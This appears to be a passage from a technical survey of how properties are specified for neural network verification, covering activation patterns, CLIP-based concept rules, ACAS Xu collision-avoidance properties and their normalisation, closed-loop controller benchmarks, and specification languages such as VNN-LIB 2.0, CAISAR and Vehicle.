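With δ = 0.99 and 1,000 images, a neuron active for 995 of them goes on the active list, one active for 4 goes on the inactive list, and one active for 700 stays free. Lowering δ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer inputs follow the pattern. Because the method checks each neuron separately and an image can deviate at any of hundreds of neurons, far fewer than 99% of the images follow the whole pattern.

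The pattern then becomes the precondition. The verifier has to prove that every input following the pattern, anywhere in the input space, gets the label 1. A VNN-LIB 1.0 query has no names for hidden neurons, so Geng and colleagues add the constraints in Marabou. For each neuron on the active list, they replace the ReLU with two linear constraints requiring its input to be at least zero and its output to equal its input. This also makes verification easier because the verifier no longer has to split on that neuron.

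Some networks have no usable pattern. In the three-class network from earlier, the input (0.8, 0.3) belongs to class 1 and (0.8, 0.2) to class 2, but both make a and c active and b inactive, so any pattern that includes one input also includes the other.

For an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, Marabou proved the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99. That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The abstract describes this as 84% of the data on MNIST, but the paper reports this proof for only one digit. At δ = 1, the pattern covers 99% of the test images of a 1, but it is too loose to be useful, because Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows the patterns of any two digits.

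The 2024 paper widens the patterns by freeing neurons that the proof does not need. Its basic algorithm, Coarsen, frees one neuron at a time and calls the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free. If the proof fails or takes more than five minutes, the neuron goes back on its list. The result is minimal in the sense that the algorithm found no further neuron to free, though a different order could give a different pattern. The main results cover three digits:

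| Digit | Neurons on the lists, before and after | Test images covered before | Test images covered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751, 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745, 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712, 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

This is a large improvement on norm balls, which cover no test images. Coarsen needs more than 700 verifier calls per digit, but a version that frees random groups of neurons needs about 30 and still covers around 93%. Some of the figures are less certain. The earlier paper reports 84% for the digit 1 with the same network and δ, while this one reports 70%. An appendix covers the other digits, but it repeats several rows to the last decimal, so it adds little evidence.

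Coverage of test images can also make a pattern look more complete than it is. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Geng and colleagues could plot the whole region where the advisory is "weak left" for one type of encounter. Boxes around three reference points covered 4% of that region, a pattern from the same points covered 11%, and the widened pattern from the whole region covered 32%.

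Larger networks gave weaker results. On CIFAR-10, no pattern exists at δ = 1, and the 2022 paper combined patterns with norm balls instead of using them alone. At ten times the usual radius, Marabou verified three of seven images, checking each against only one of the nine wrong labels. For VGG-19, a network for ImageNet photographs, the 2024 paper could estimate patterns but not verify them.

### Can a pattern expose the network's own errors?

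Suppose a network misclassifies some sloppily written 7s as 1s. Those 7s may activate the same neurons as genuine 1s and so match the pattern for 1. The verifier can still prove that the network labels every input with this pattern as 1, including the misclassified 7s. The proof shows that the network gives inputs with similar internal states the same label, whether or not that label is right.

The 2022 paper shows such a case, a test image labelled 7 that follows the verified pattern for 1. Geng and colleagues attribute these cases to noisy labels, because some of the images look ambiguous to people too. They may be right about this image, but the proof would have succeeded even if the 7 had been legible. At δ = 0.99, their table lists 24 test images that follow the pattern of a digit other than their own, but none for the digit 1, which is hard to reconcile with the image they show.

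Widening a pattern does not help with this problem. Coarsen stops where the network's answer might change, which may not be the true boundary between 1s and 7s. The 2024 paper reports how many images of the right digit its wider patterns cover, but not how many images of other digits they cover. The network would misclassify any covered image of another digit, because the proof guarantees that it gives every covered image the pattern's label.

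Restricting a norm ball to inputs that follow a pattern can even exclude errors that checking the full ball would find. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images from the 2021 competition for which a small perturbation was known to change the label. When they restricted each ball to inputs that follow the pattern, at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all seven robust at a radius of 0.05. The network still mislabeled the perturbed images, which still looked like the originals, but they no longer counted as violations because they did not follow the pattern.

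A pattern can expose some errors. The method uses labels to select the training images, so a network that called most 1s "7" would fail the check for 1. If two patterns overlap, the network does not separate the two classes internally. Patterns can also be used to flag inputs in operation, because an input that follows no pattern isn't covered by any proof. On VGG-19, the patterns rejected every adversarial image that the researchers made from images that followed them. But each pattern covered on average only about 40% of the training images of its class, so this check would also flag most ordinary photographs.

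A specification can catch errors that a neural network makes consistently only if it comes from a source outside that network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives specifications from conventional algorithms for the same task, such as controlling congestion on a computer network. These specifications can apply to other neural networks, and an engineer can check them against what is known about the task. But the method requires a conventional algorithm, and people turned to neural networks for recognizing stop signs because they lacked a good one.

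### Concepts read from captions

Mangal and colleagues write specifications in terms of visible features, such as wheels or ears. Their language, Con_spec, can compare how strongly two concepts are present in an image:

> if the network predicts "truck", then wheels > ears

A violation would suggest that the network predicted "truck" for the wrong reasons. The language also allows rules in the other direction, such as "an image with wheels and metal but no ears must be a car or a truck".

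Mangal and colleagues measure the strength of each concept in an image using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP turns both images and sentences into lists of 512 numbers, called embeddings, so that the embeddings of an image and its caption point in nearly the same direction. To represent "metallic", they average the embeddings of several captions that mention a metallic object. The strength of "metallic" in an image is the cosine of the angle between that average and the image's embedding.

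A query that contained CLIP's whole image encoder would be too large to solve. The researchers therefore use training images to fit a matrix M and a vector d that turn the tested network's last hidden values, w, into an approximate CLIP embedding, z. If q_wheels and q_ears are the two concept directions, scaled to length 1, the rule is violated when:

> z = Mw + d,  and  z · q_ears ≥ z · q_wheels

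The cosine formula also divides by the length of z, but that length is the same on both sides and cancels, so what remains is linear. The tested network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, has only one linear layer after w, so the solver needed at most a few seconds per rule.

The query's inputs, however, are values of w rather than images. Mangal and colleagues confine them to a box that spans the values for training images that the network classifies as trucks. Many points in the box correspond to no image. They attribute many of the violations they found to these points, and conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. Splitting the truck images into 11 smaller boxes reduced the violations. Two of those boxes satisfied every rule, but each contained only a single point.

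If the concept map is wrong, the proof establishes a relation between directions in an embedding space that may be unrelated to wheels or ears. Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only relative to the map, so they test the map statistically. On test images of trucks, for example, "wheels" should be stronger than "wings". Nearly all such comparisons held consistently for trucks, except those involving "text". They verify only comparisons that hold for more than 95% of training images, and they expect larger vision-language models to give better maps.

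These tests are weakest where the network makes mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the ResNet18 classifies a plane as a ship. CLIP classifies the plane correctly from the image, but classifies it as a ship from the embedding that the map computes from the ResNet18's hidden values. The map reproduces the mistake, so a rule about what ships look like might well hold for this plane. The ResNet18 misclassifies only 3.3% of test images, so a map could reproduce all of its mistakes and still pass a 95% threshold. CLIP's own encoder would give a more independent check, but the verifier would then have to process that encoder too.

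Larger models may not remove the problem either. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that no CLIP-like embedding space can be ideal, even in a simplified world of objects, attributes and spatial relations. Comparing wheels with ears may not require much of the embedding space, but "a stop sign facing the car" involves a spatial relation.

Later work has used these concepts to find faults rather than to prove properties. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) summarize how strongly each concept usually appears for each class, then use the summaries to locate faults in a ResNet classifier and filter out suspect predictions at runtime. *CAFD* (2026) also uses CLIP concepts to detect faults. An imperfect concept map is easier to tolerate here because a false alarm only means that someone looks at an image again, and nobody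 relies on the result as a guarantee.

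## How does an engineer's requirement become a constraint on raw inputs and outputs?

A controller's inputs usually have names and units, so its requirements can be defined without a second network. But whoever writes the property has to supply many numbers that the engineer's sentence leaves out, and convert them from units such as feet or degrees to the scale the network uses.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes measurements of its own aircraft (the ownship) and another aircraft (the intruder), and advises "clear of conflict" (do nothing) or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design stored this advice in a table of more than 2 GB. Researchers compressed the table into 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB.

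Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship.

### From the sentence to the query

The table gives the published bounds for property 3 and the converted values that the network receives. The converted values come from *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for CAISAR, a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers.

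| Input | Bounds in ordinary units | Bounds on the network's scale |
|---|---|---|
| X_0, distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| X_1, direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| X_2, intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | at least 3.10 radians | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| X_3, ownship's speed | at least 980 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |
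| X_4, intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |

"Directly ahead" became an angle of at most 0.06 radians, or 3.4 degrees, to either side. At 1,800 feet, the intruder can be up to 108 feet off the ownship's line of flight. "Moving towards" became a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) means exactly opposite headings. Angles run from −π to π, so this bound covers headings up to 2.4 degrees from head-on, but only on one side. An intruder that is one degree off in the other direction has a relative heading of −3.12 and falls outside the property. To cover it, property 3 would need a second range, from −π to −3.10, joined to the first by "or", as property 6 does for a different angle.

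The sentence gives no distance or speed, but the bounds restrict both. Both speed limits become exactly 0.3 when converted to the network's scale, and the distance of 55,947.691 feet in property 1 becomes 0.6. The writers apparently chose round numbers on that scale and converted them back, so these limits may have no particular meaning in aviation.

The conversion, called normalisation, gives all inputs similar ranges, which helps training. CAISAR's figures correspond to subtracting 19,791 feet from the distance and dividing by 60,261. The conversion divides angles by 2π and uses a separate formula for each of the two speeds. The writer also has to add the upper limits missing from the published property, which are π for the heading and 1,200 feet per second for the speeds.

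The advice also depends on the previous advice and on the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The designers trained a separate network for each combination of five possible values of the previous advice and nine values of the time, so the writer of a property specifies these two quantities by choosing networks instead of setting bounds. Katz and colleagues tested property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks. The three they left out apply when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not reach the same altitude for at least 60 seconds. If neither aircraft turns, they will have passed each other by then and be more than 20 miles apart, so "clear of conflict" is sensible advice.

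The annual verification competition applies property 3 to all 45 networks, including three it was not meant for. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* does the same and reports violations in exactly those three. The query file does not show which networks the property was meant for.

As noted earlier, the lowest score wins in these networks, so a violation means that the score for "clear of conflict", Y_0, is at most as high as each of the other four. Without the declarations, and with the bounds rounded outwards so that no covered encounter drops out, the query is:

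```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.30354))
(assert (<= X_0 -0.29855))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.00955))
(assert (<= X_1 0.00955))
(assert (>= X_2 0.49338))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
(assert (>= X_3 0.3))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
(assert (>= X_4 0.3))
(assert (<= X_4 0.5))

; not Q: "clear of conflict" has the lowest score
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks in a total of 7.8 hours.

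### How one slip changes what is proved

If the writer follows the classifier convention and reverses the last four comparisons, the verifier will search for an encounter in which "clear of conflict" has the worst score. That is the correct score in a near-collision, so a good network would appear to fail, and a network that always recommended "clear of conflict" would pass.

MathWorks avoids this problem by multiplying the outputs by −1, so that the highest score wins. This also reverses the wording of the requirements. Property 2 originally required that the score for "clear of conflict" not be the maximum, but in the MathWorks version it must not be the minimum. Anyone who combined the network from one source with the query from the other would verify the wrong property.

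Forgetting to normalise can be worse. If the writer enters 3.10 for the heading but keeps the upper limit of 0.5, no input satisfies both constraints, so the verifier finds no counterexample and reports the property as proved, whatever the network outputs. An unconverted distance of 1,500 would describe an intruder about 17,000 miles away. Leaving 0.06 unconverted in the direction bounds is the hardest mistake to notice, because 0.06 is also a valid value on the network's scale. It widens "directly ahead" from 3.4 degrees to 21.6. A proof would still cover the intended encounters, but a counterexample might lie well outside them.

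The outputs are scaled too. This doesn't affect property 3, which only compares scores, but property 1 limits a score to at most 1,500, which CAISAR converts to 3.99. A query that kept 1,500 would set the limit 376 times too high, so a proof of it would be almost worthless.

Checking a constraint against the original sentence often won't expose a mistake. Property 4 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the ownship. Katz and colleagues give the intruder a speed of 700 to 800 feet per second, while MathWorks's table gives 0 to 400. These ranges don't overlap, but both fit the description because the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second or more.

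### The embedding gap

All of these mistakes occur in the embedding gap, described earlier for sentences. Here it is the gap between the quantities an engineer reasons about and the vectors a network receives. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an embedding e that turns a problem into a vector for the network f, an unembedding u that turns the network's output into an answer, and the rest of the program, s, which uses that answer. In ACAS Xu, e converts 1,500 feet to −0.3035, and u returns the advice with the lowest of the five scores.

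A proof about the whole program then needs three lemmas:

> 1. Ξ(f)
> 2. for all g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
> 3. for all h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h))

Ξ is the property of the input and output vectors that the verifier checks. Φ is the same requirement in the problem's terms, such as "with an intruder at 1,500 to 1,800 feet, the advice is not 'clear of conflict'". Ψ is what the user wants from the system, such as "the aircraft do not collide".

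For property 3, lemma 2 requires showing that e maps every encounter in the table into the query's box and that u picks the lowest score. If the aircraft's software subtracted a different average distance from the one used in the query, the verifier's proof of lemma 1 would still be correct, but lemma 2 would be false. Lemmas 2 and 3 do not depend on the particular network f, so if engineers retrain the network, they only have to prove lemma 1 again.

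People usually don't write lemma 2 down, because the query contains neither e nor u. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Vehicle is the only specification language that has tried to include them.

The gap also lets in meaningless inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. Writers can express this exactly as "x = 0 or x = 1", but each "or" requires much more computation to verify, and ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations. Writers therefore usually relax the condition to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also admits values such as 0.005 and 0.97.

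Suppose a network computes:

```
y = ReLU(2x - 1) + ReLU(1 - 2x)
```

The network outputs 1 for both "yes" and "no", which meets the requirement that y be at least 0.5. At x = 0.5, however, it outputs 0, so the verifier reports a counterexample that is neither yes nor no. A proof over the whole interval would still be valid for both real answers. The ACAS Xu designers avoided this problem for the previous advice, which is one of the system's inputs, by training a separate network for each possible value, but each query then has to be repeated for every network.

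### When the requirement concerns a trajectory

Lemma 3 fails for property 3, because avoiding one piece of bad advice doesn't prevent a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such properties describe a single run of the network and leave out how the aircraft responds and what the system advises a second later.

Property 3 is an extreme case because, when the two aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter it covers ends in a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. Bak and Tran use that term for aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The aircraft in property 3 approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they come within 500 feet in at most 0.67 seconds. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship sideways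 by about 12 feet.

To state that the aircraft never collide, the writer needs a model of the aircraft, called the plant:

> if s₁ is a starting state and each next state is plant(sᵢ, advice(sᵢ)), then no state sₙ is a collision

The specification includes the definition of the plant. In Bak and Tran's model, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows the network's advice immediately. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, and the network gives new advice every second. A system that isn't safe under these assumptions is unlikely to be safe in real flights, which are less orderly.

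Bak and Tran also changed the system slightly, by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. This leaves finitely many inputs, so they can run the networks on them instead of analysing the layers. They then work backwards from each group of collision states:

1. Compute all states that could have led there one second earlier, for each possible turn.
2. Run the networks on the grid points among those states, and keep the ones where the network would have advised that turn.
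3. Repeat until no states are left, which rules out this group of collisions, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to be a valid start.

When the proof failed, they made the grid finer until they found collisions that also occur without rounding, even though the networks had passed property 3 five years earlier. They could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter assumptions about the ownship's speed.

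### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

Most tools for closed loops work forwards. They enclose all possible starting states in a set, compute the set of states after one control step, and then repeat this for each later step. Each step slightly overestimates the set, and the next step starts from the overestimate, so the errors can build up.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the current state of these tools. Four of them attempted 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, a quadrotor, pendulums and spacecraft docking. The requirements ask the system to stay in a safe set, to avoid an unsafe one, to reach a goal in time, or a mixture of these, over periods from 0.4 to 40 seconds. Some benchmarks have several versions, which the table counts separately:

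| Tool | Attempted | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

One of CORA's proofs, for balancing a pole on a cart, covers a starting set with only 40% of the required radius in each dimension. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons. The results have hardly changed since 2025.

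No tool solved the docking benchmark, which requires a spacecraft to stay under a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this non-linear requirement. CORA's results suggest another cause, because its enclosure of the possible states grew uncontrollably even though simulated flights looked stable.

How the network is connected to the plant can change the verdict. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the angle must be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a controller that updates its force every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, and it found a starting point from which the pendulum enters the required range too late. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different systems.

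The benchmarks have no formal specification language. The organizers distribute the requirements as plain text, which contains mistakes. The attitude-control benchmark lists a region that the system must not reach, then says the aim is to show this requirement does not hold. Three tools report proving the requirement. immrax's results table marks it as refuted, but its text describes it as verified.

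Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend, and its text contains several errors. It gives an advised climb rate of 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) list the same advice in feet per minute, which makes it 25 feet per second. The unit matters because the simulated pilot stops accelerating on reaching the advised rate. At 25 feet per second this can happen within the benchmark's ten seconds, but at 1,500 feet per second it never would. The text also describes the time until the aircraft meet as falling by one each second, while the equation adds one. VerticalCAS follows the advice with the highest score, whereas ACAS Xu follows the lowest.

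The tools agree on every VerticalCAS case they share, so their code probably uses the same values. Anyone writing a new tool from the text alone could get different answers. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format like VNN-LIB that would also record the control period and the connection between network and plant.

### Working backwards from the system

These tools verify a system only over a fixed number of seconds. To prove that a system is safe indefinitely, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) starts from the requirement on the system and derives the property that the network needs.

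Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and returns a change in sideways velocity, c. The property it has to satisfy is:

> if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

These numbers come from the car's motion. Let p₀ be its previous position and p₁ its current one, measured from the centre of the road. If the velocity and the wind stayed the same, the car would move by p₁ − p₀ again and reach 2p₁ − p₀. The network's correction changes this to 2p₁ − p₀ + c. With perfect sensors, the property would keep that position within 1.25 of the centre. Sensor errors can add up to 0.75, because the current reading counts twice and the previous one once, and the wind can add up to 1. The car therefore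 stays less than 3 units from the centre. Its next sensor reading is then within 3.25, and the same argument applies to the next step.

A verifier can check this property with an ordinary query about one run of the network. Finding the property is difficult and takes someone who can work out the car's motion and choose a condition that still holds after every step. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof in four theorem provers, programs that check mathematical arguments. They also proved that a medical device with continuous dynamics stays safe indefinitely.

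### Who writes the properties in practice?

Cordeiro and colleagues attribute the ACAS Xu properties to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Julian and Kochenderfer, two of the 2017 paper's five authors, had helped compress the original table into networks, and the other three included verification specialists. The paper reports the solver's running time to the second, but not how long people spent on the properties.

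Even these experts revised their judgement of property 2 after seeing the results. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, and Katz and colleagues found that 35 of 36 networks violated it. They later decided that this was acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice. But a counterexample to property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, and they planned to retrain that network. The verifier reports both counterexamples in the same way, so someone who knows the system has to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

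The main regulatory account is *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace. It applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, which maintenance staff use on the ground. In slides on the project, Collins Aerospace (2023) connects robustness with inputs near the boundary of the conditions the system is designed for. To turn this requirement into a query, someone has to decide where the boundary lies for each sensor.

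EASA reports that the methods could check stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and that the remaining challenge is the scalability and applicability of the tools. In its summary, EASA credits both organisations with the work but doesn't give a figure for the effort of writing the properties. EASA later chose ACAS Xu as one of three test cases for a research project on approving machine learning in aviation.

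In *Pipelined Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning For Robust Systems* (2026), Collins Aerospace lists the skill needed to use a property specification language as a barrier to formal methods in general. It also lists scalability, interfaces designed for experts and a lack of commercially supported tools.

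## What do specification languages take over from the expert?

Much of the expert work described so far is translation. The expert negates the postcondition, merges two copies of a network into one file, or converts feet to the network's scale. Several specification languages come with a compiler that can do this work, but the person writing the specification still has to choose the property.

### The gaps in VNN-LIB 1.0

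VNN-LIB 1.0 leaves nearly all the translation to the writer. It requires manual negation, allows only one network per query, and doesn't let the writer define "valid pixel" or "class 7 wins" once and reuse the definition. As a result, an image query runs to thousands of lines, and checking 100 images takes 100 such files. The format also cannot refer to a dataset, although Cordeiro and colleagues note that training sets can contain hundreds of millions of items.

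A script can generate the files, but then the script is the real specification, and a reviewer has to read its code to find out what the verifier proved.

The format also lacks a formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that verifiers have implemented incompatible variants of it. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes VNN-LIB as allowing only constraints joined by "and", while Roy and colleagues include "or" among the connectives that version 2.0 shares with 1.0. Without a formal semantics, nobody can prove that a tool preserves meaning when it generates or simplifies queries.

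Merging networks gets around the one-network limit, but the verifier then analyses a file that nobody deploys. It also cannot detect that two parts of the file are copies of the same network, so it cannot share bounds between them, the technique that made VHAGaR fast.

### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on December 14, 2025, after asking the field's mailing list for comments in July. A query now begins by declaring each network, with the shapes and number types of its inputs and outputs. The monotonicity check for the credit network, which needed a merged file in version 1.0, can use the original ONNX file. Without the version line and the bounds of 0 and 1 on each input, the query is:

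```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output S real [1]))

(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input B real [2])
  (declare-output T real [1]))

; P: B earns at least as much as A and has the same debt
(assert (>= B[0] A[0]))
(assert (== B[1] A[1]))

; not Q: B scores less than A
(assert (< T[0] S[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line specifies that both declarations refer to the same model file, so the verifier can reuse results about one copy for the other. The last line uses a strict comparison, which the grammar allows, but a verifier that handles only "at least" and "at most" would still need the margin of 0.001.

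The grammar allows only letters, digits and underscores in names, so a parser that follows it would reject the example in Roy and colleagues' own paper, which calls the second network `f-copy`.

Version 2.0 removes some of the difficulties from earlier sections but not others:

| Difficulty | What the writer can do in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one network | Declare the network twice, with `equal-to` |
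| A network and its retrained version | Declare both, with `isomorphic-to` if they differ only in their weights |
| A precondition on hidden neurons, as in activation patterns | Name the hidden values with `declare-hidden` |
| An image that comes with separate sensor data | Declare several inputs |
| A rotation angle that is not an input of the network | Nothing new, because every variable belongs to a network |
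| A confidence threshold | Nothing new, because the arithmetic has no exponentials |

A query that refers to hidden values may stop working when someone exports the network again, because a `declare-hidden` line has to give the name of a tensor inside the ONNX file, and the export may change that name. Other names in a query normally don't have to match those in the file, so a query without hidden values still works.

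The number types specify whether the verifier must account for rounding, which version 1.0 left open. It must do so if a query declares its networks with `float32`. By declaring them with `real`, the writer permits exact arithmetic and accepts that the result may not hold for the deployed network. This is a practical concern. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers have proved over the real numbers.

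The types also restrict what a query can compare. The `isomorphic-to` line allows two networks to have different number types, but a comparison requires the same type on both sides, and the standard does not convert between types. If a compressed network returns 8-bit integers and the original returns `float32`, the writer can compare their outputs only by declaring everything as `real`.

A query's meaning also depends on what the network computes, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation defines convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in one sentence, without a formula. A working group has been preparing a precise version of ONNX for safety-related uses since 2024, but it had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues wrote.

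Roy and colleagues work around this with a "network theory", a list of what any model format has to supply, including its number types, a way to refer to hidden values, and the function that each model computes. They define VNN-LIB in terms of this list, so a new ONNX version requires new entries but no change to VNN-LIB. But the definition is only as precise as the entries. Until someone formalises ONNX, two verifiers can compute different outputs for the same network and input, even if they interpret the query in the same way.

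Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, a theorem prover, to check that its definitions are consistent with each other. Developers can build on this to prove that their own tools follow the standard, but it does not show that existing verifiers do. A verifier may support only part of the language, so the standard includes a command that makes a verifier list its capabilities, and VNN-LIB's *Solver Database* collects these lists.

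The writer still has to negate the property by hand, because assertions contain no quantifiers such as "for all". Version 2.0 also has no reusable definitions and cannot load a dataset. For a handwritten digit, one network declaration replaces 794 variable declarations, but the 1,568 pixel bounds remain, because an index can select only one pixel. Roy and colleagues intend the format as a common target for higher-level tools, which can supply the missing features.

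### DNNP and CAISAR

*DNNV* (2021) gives many verifiers a common interface. Its language, DNNP, is embedded in Python, so a writer can import Python libraries, name intermediate values and state a property with the quantifier `Forall`. DNNP's published grammar includes `Forall`, although Cordeiro and colleagues describe the language as lacking quantifiers. DNNV can also restructure a network to remove operators that a verifier does not support, which otherwise takes someone who knows both the network and the verifier.

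*Vehicle* (2022), an early paper on a competing language, objects that DNNP has no types and takes its meaning from Python, which makes it hard to connect to a theorem prover. The person writing the specification also has to make sure all dimensions match. The same paper describes Socrates, a language that can state that no more than 10% of inputs violate a property. However, Socrates mainly supports robustness, and the user has to define the network's layers again inside the specification.

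The French research institute CEA-List built CAISAR on Why3, a platform for verifying ordinary programs. In a CAISAR specification, the user can load networks and datasets, apply one network to another's output, and write "for all" directly. CAISAR then produces input for nine tools, including αβ-CROWN, Marabou and general-purpose logic solvers.

CAISAR's main technique is to move parts of the specification into the network. Alberti and colleagues illustrate it with a requirement on two networks, where the second takes the first one's output as an input:

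> nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB cannot express this. CAISAR builds a third network that takes x₀, x₁ and ε and computes the whole left-hand side, so the query needs only one comparison. Afzal et al. and Boetius and Leue designed similar constructions for particular kinds of property, but CAISAR derives the network from the specification. It does this only for simple arithmetic, because few verifiers support operators such as "if".

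The same technique handles normalisation. Alberti and colleagues state the ACAS Xu properties in feet and other ordinary units and add the conversion formulas to the specification, and CAISAR then builds those formulas into the network. The writer no longer converts each bound by hand, which prevents many of the slips described in the previous section. The writer still has to get the conversion constants right, because CAISAR cannot check, for example, what average distance the designers subtracted.

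The convenience has a price. Alberti and colleagues checked each of the ten properties on one network, first with bounds that people had normalised and then with normalisation inside the network:

| Verifier | Normalised bounds | Normalisation inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 6 proved, 4 timed out | 2 proved, 8 timed out |
| nnenum | 8 proved, 2 refuted | 6 proved, 1 refuted, 3 crashed |
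| maraboupy | 6 proved, 2 refuted, 2 timed out | 4 refuted, 6 timed out |

Alberti and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the added layers, which handle numbers one at a time, while verifiers are built for large tensors. The last row is more worrying, because all four refutations by maraboupy, the Python interface to Marabou, in the right-hand column concern properties that nnenum proved. Maraboupy also refuted one of them, property 10, with the normalised bounds, although Marabou itself proved it. Alberti and colleagues suspect a mismatch in numerical precision and reported the problem to Marabou's developers. A writer who had used only maraboupy might have spent days looking for a mistake in a correct specification.

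Other case studies show a similar trade-off between generality and speed. CAISAR can translate a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, into a network. On ten robustness queries, PyRAT then gave the same answers as SAVer, a specialised tool, but took about 20 seconds per query, while SAVer took about 45 milliseconds.

CAISAR made the following two properties easy to write, but someone still has to find a formulation that a verifier can handle. For a robustness property of two networks in sequence, PyRAT and nnenum timed out after an hour and maraboupy reported the property as invalid. For a property requiring two networks with five inputs to give nearly equal outputs, every verifier timed out.

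### Local robustness in Vehicle

Vehicle is a functional programming language for properties. This specification covers local robustness for the network with two inputs and three classes, around any number of seeds:

```
type Input = Tensor Real [2]
type Class = Index 3

@network
scores : Input -> Tensor Real [3]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat

@dataset
seeds : Tensor Input [n]

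@dataset
labels : Tensor Class [n]

near : Input -> Input -> Bool
near seed x = forall i .
  -epsilon <= (x ! i) - (seed ! i) <= epsilon

wins : Class -> Input -> Bool
wins c x = forall d .
  d != c => scores x ! c > scores x ! d

@property
robust : Tensor Bool [n]
robust = foreach i . forall x .
  near (seeds ! i) x => wins (labels ! i) x
```

The expression `x ! i` means element i of x. When running Vehicle, the user supplies the ONNX file, the two datasets and a value for ε. The last two lines state the property almost as a mathematician would, with no negation. A version for images would need a second pixel index and a condition that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, but it would be about the same length, however many images the dataset contains.

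Vehicle negates the property and splits it into queries automatically. For the seed (0.5, 0.5), it writes two queries, one for each class that could overtake class 1. With ten classes and 100 images, there would be 900 queries.

Vehicle also writes a plan file that records how to combine the answers, as Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* explains. A "for all" property holds if none of its queries has a solution, and a "there exists" property holds if at least one does. In the example, `robust` is a list with one result per seed, so Vehicle still reports which seeds succeed when others fail. Vehicle reports a counterexample as values of the specification's variables, so if the writer stated the property in feet, the counterexample is in feet.

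Vehicle treats normalisation as an ordinary function in the specification, as *Vehicle* (2024) demonstrates with a car controller. CAISAR adds the conversion to the network, whereas Vehicle works it into the query's constraints. Vehicle's types also include tensor sizes, so the type-checker would reject a reference to a fourth class in this example before any verifier ran. Cordeiro and colleagues note that CAISAR's language cannot express sizes this way.

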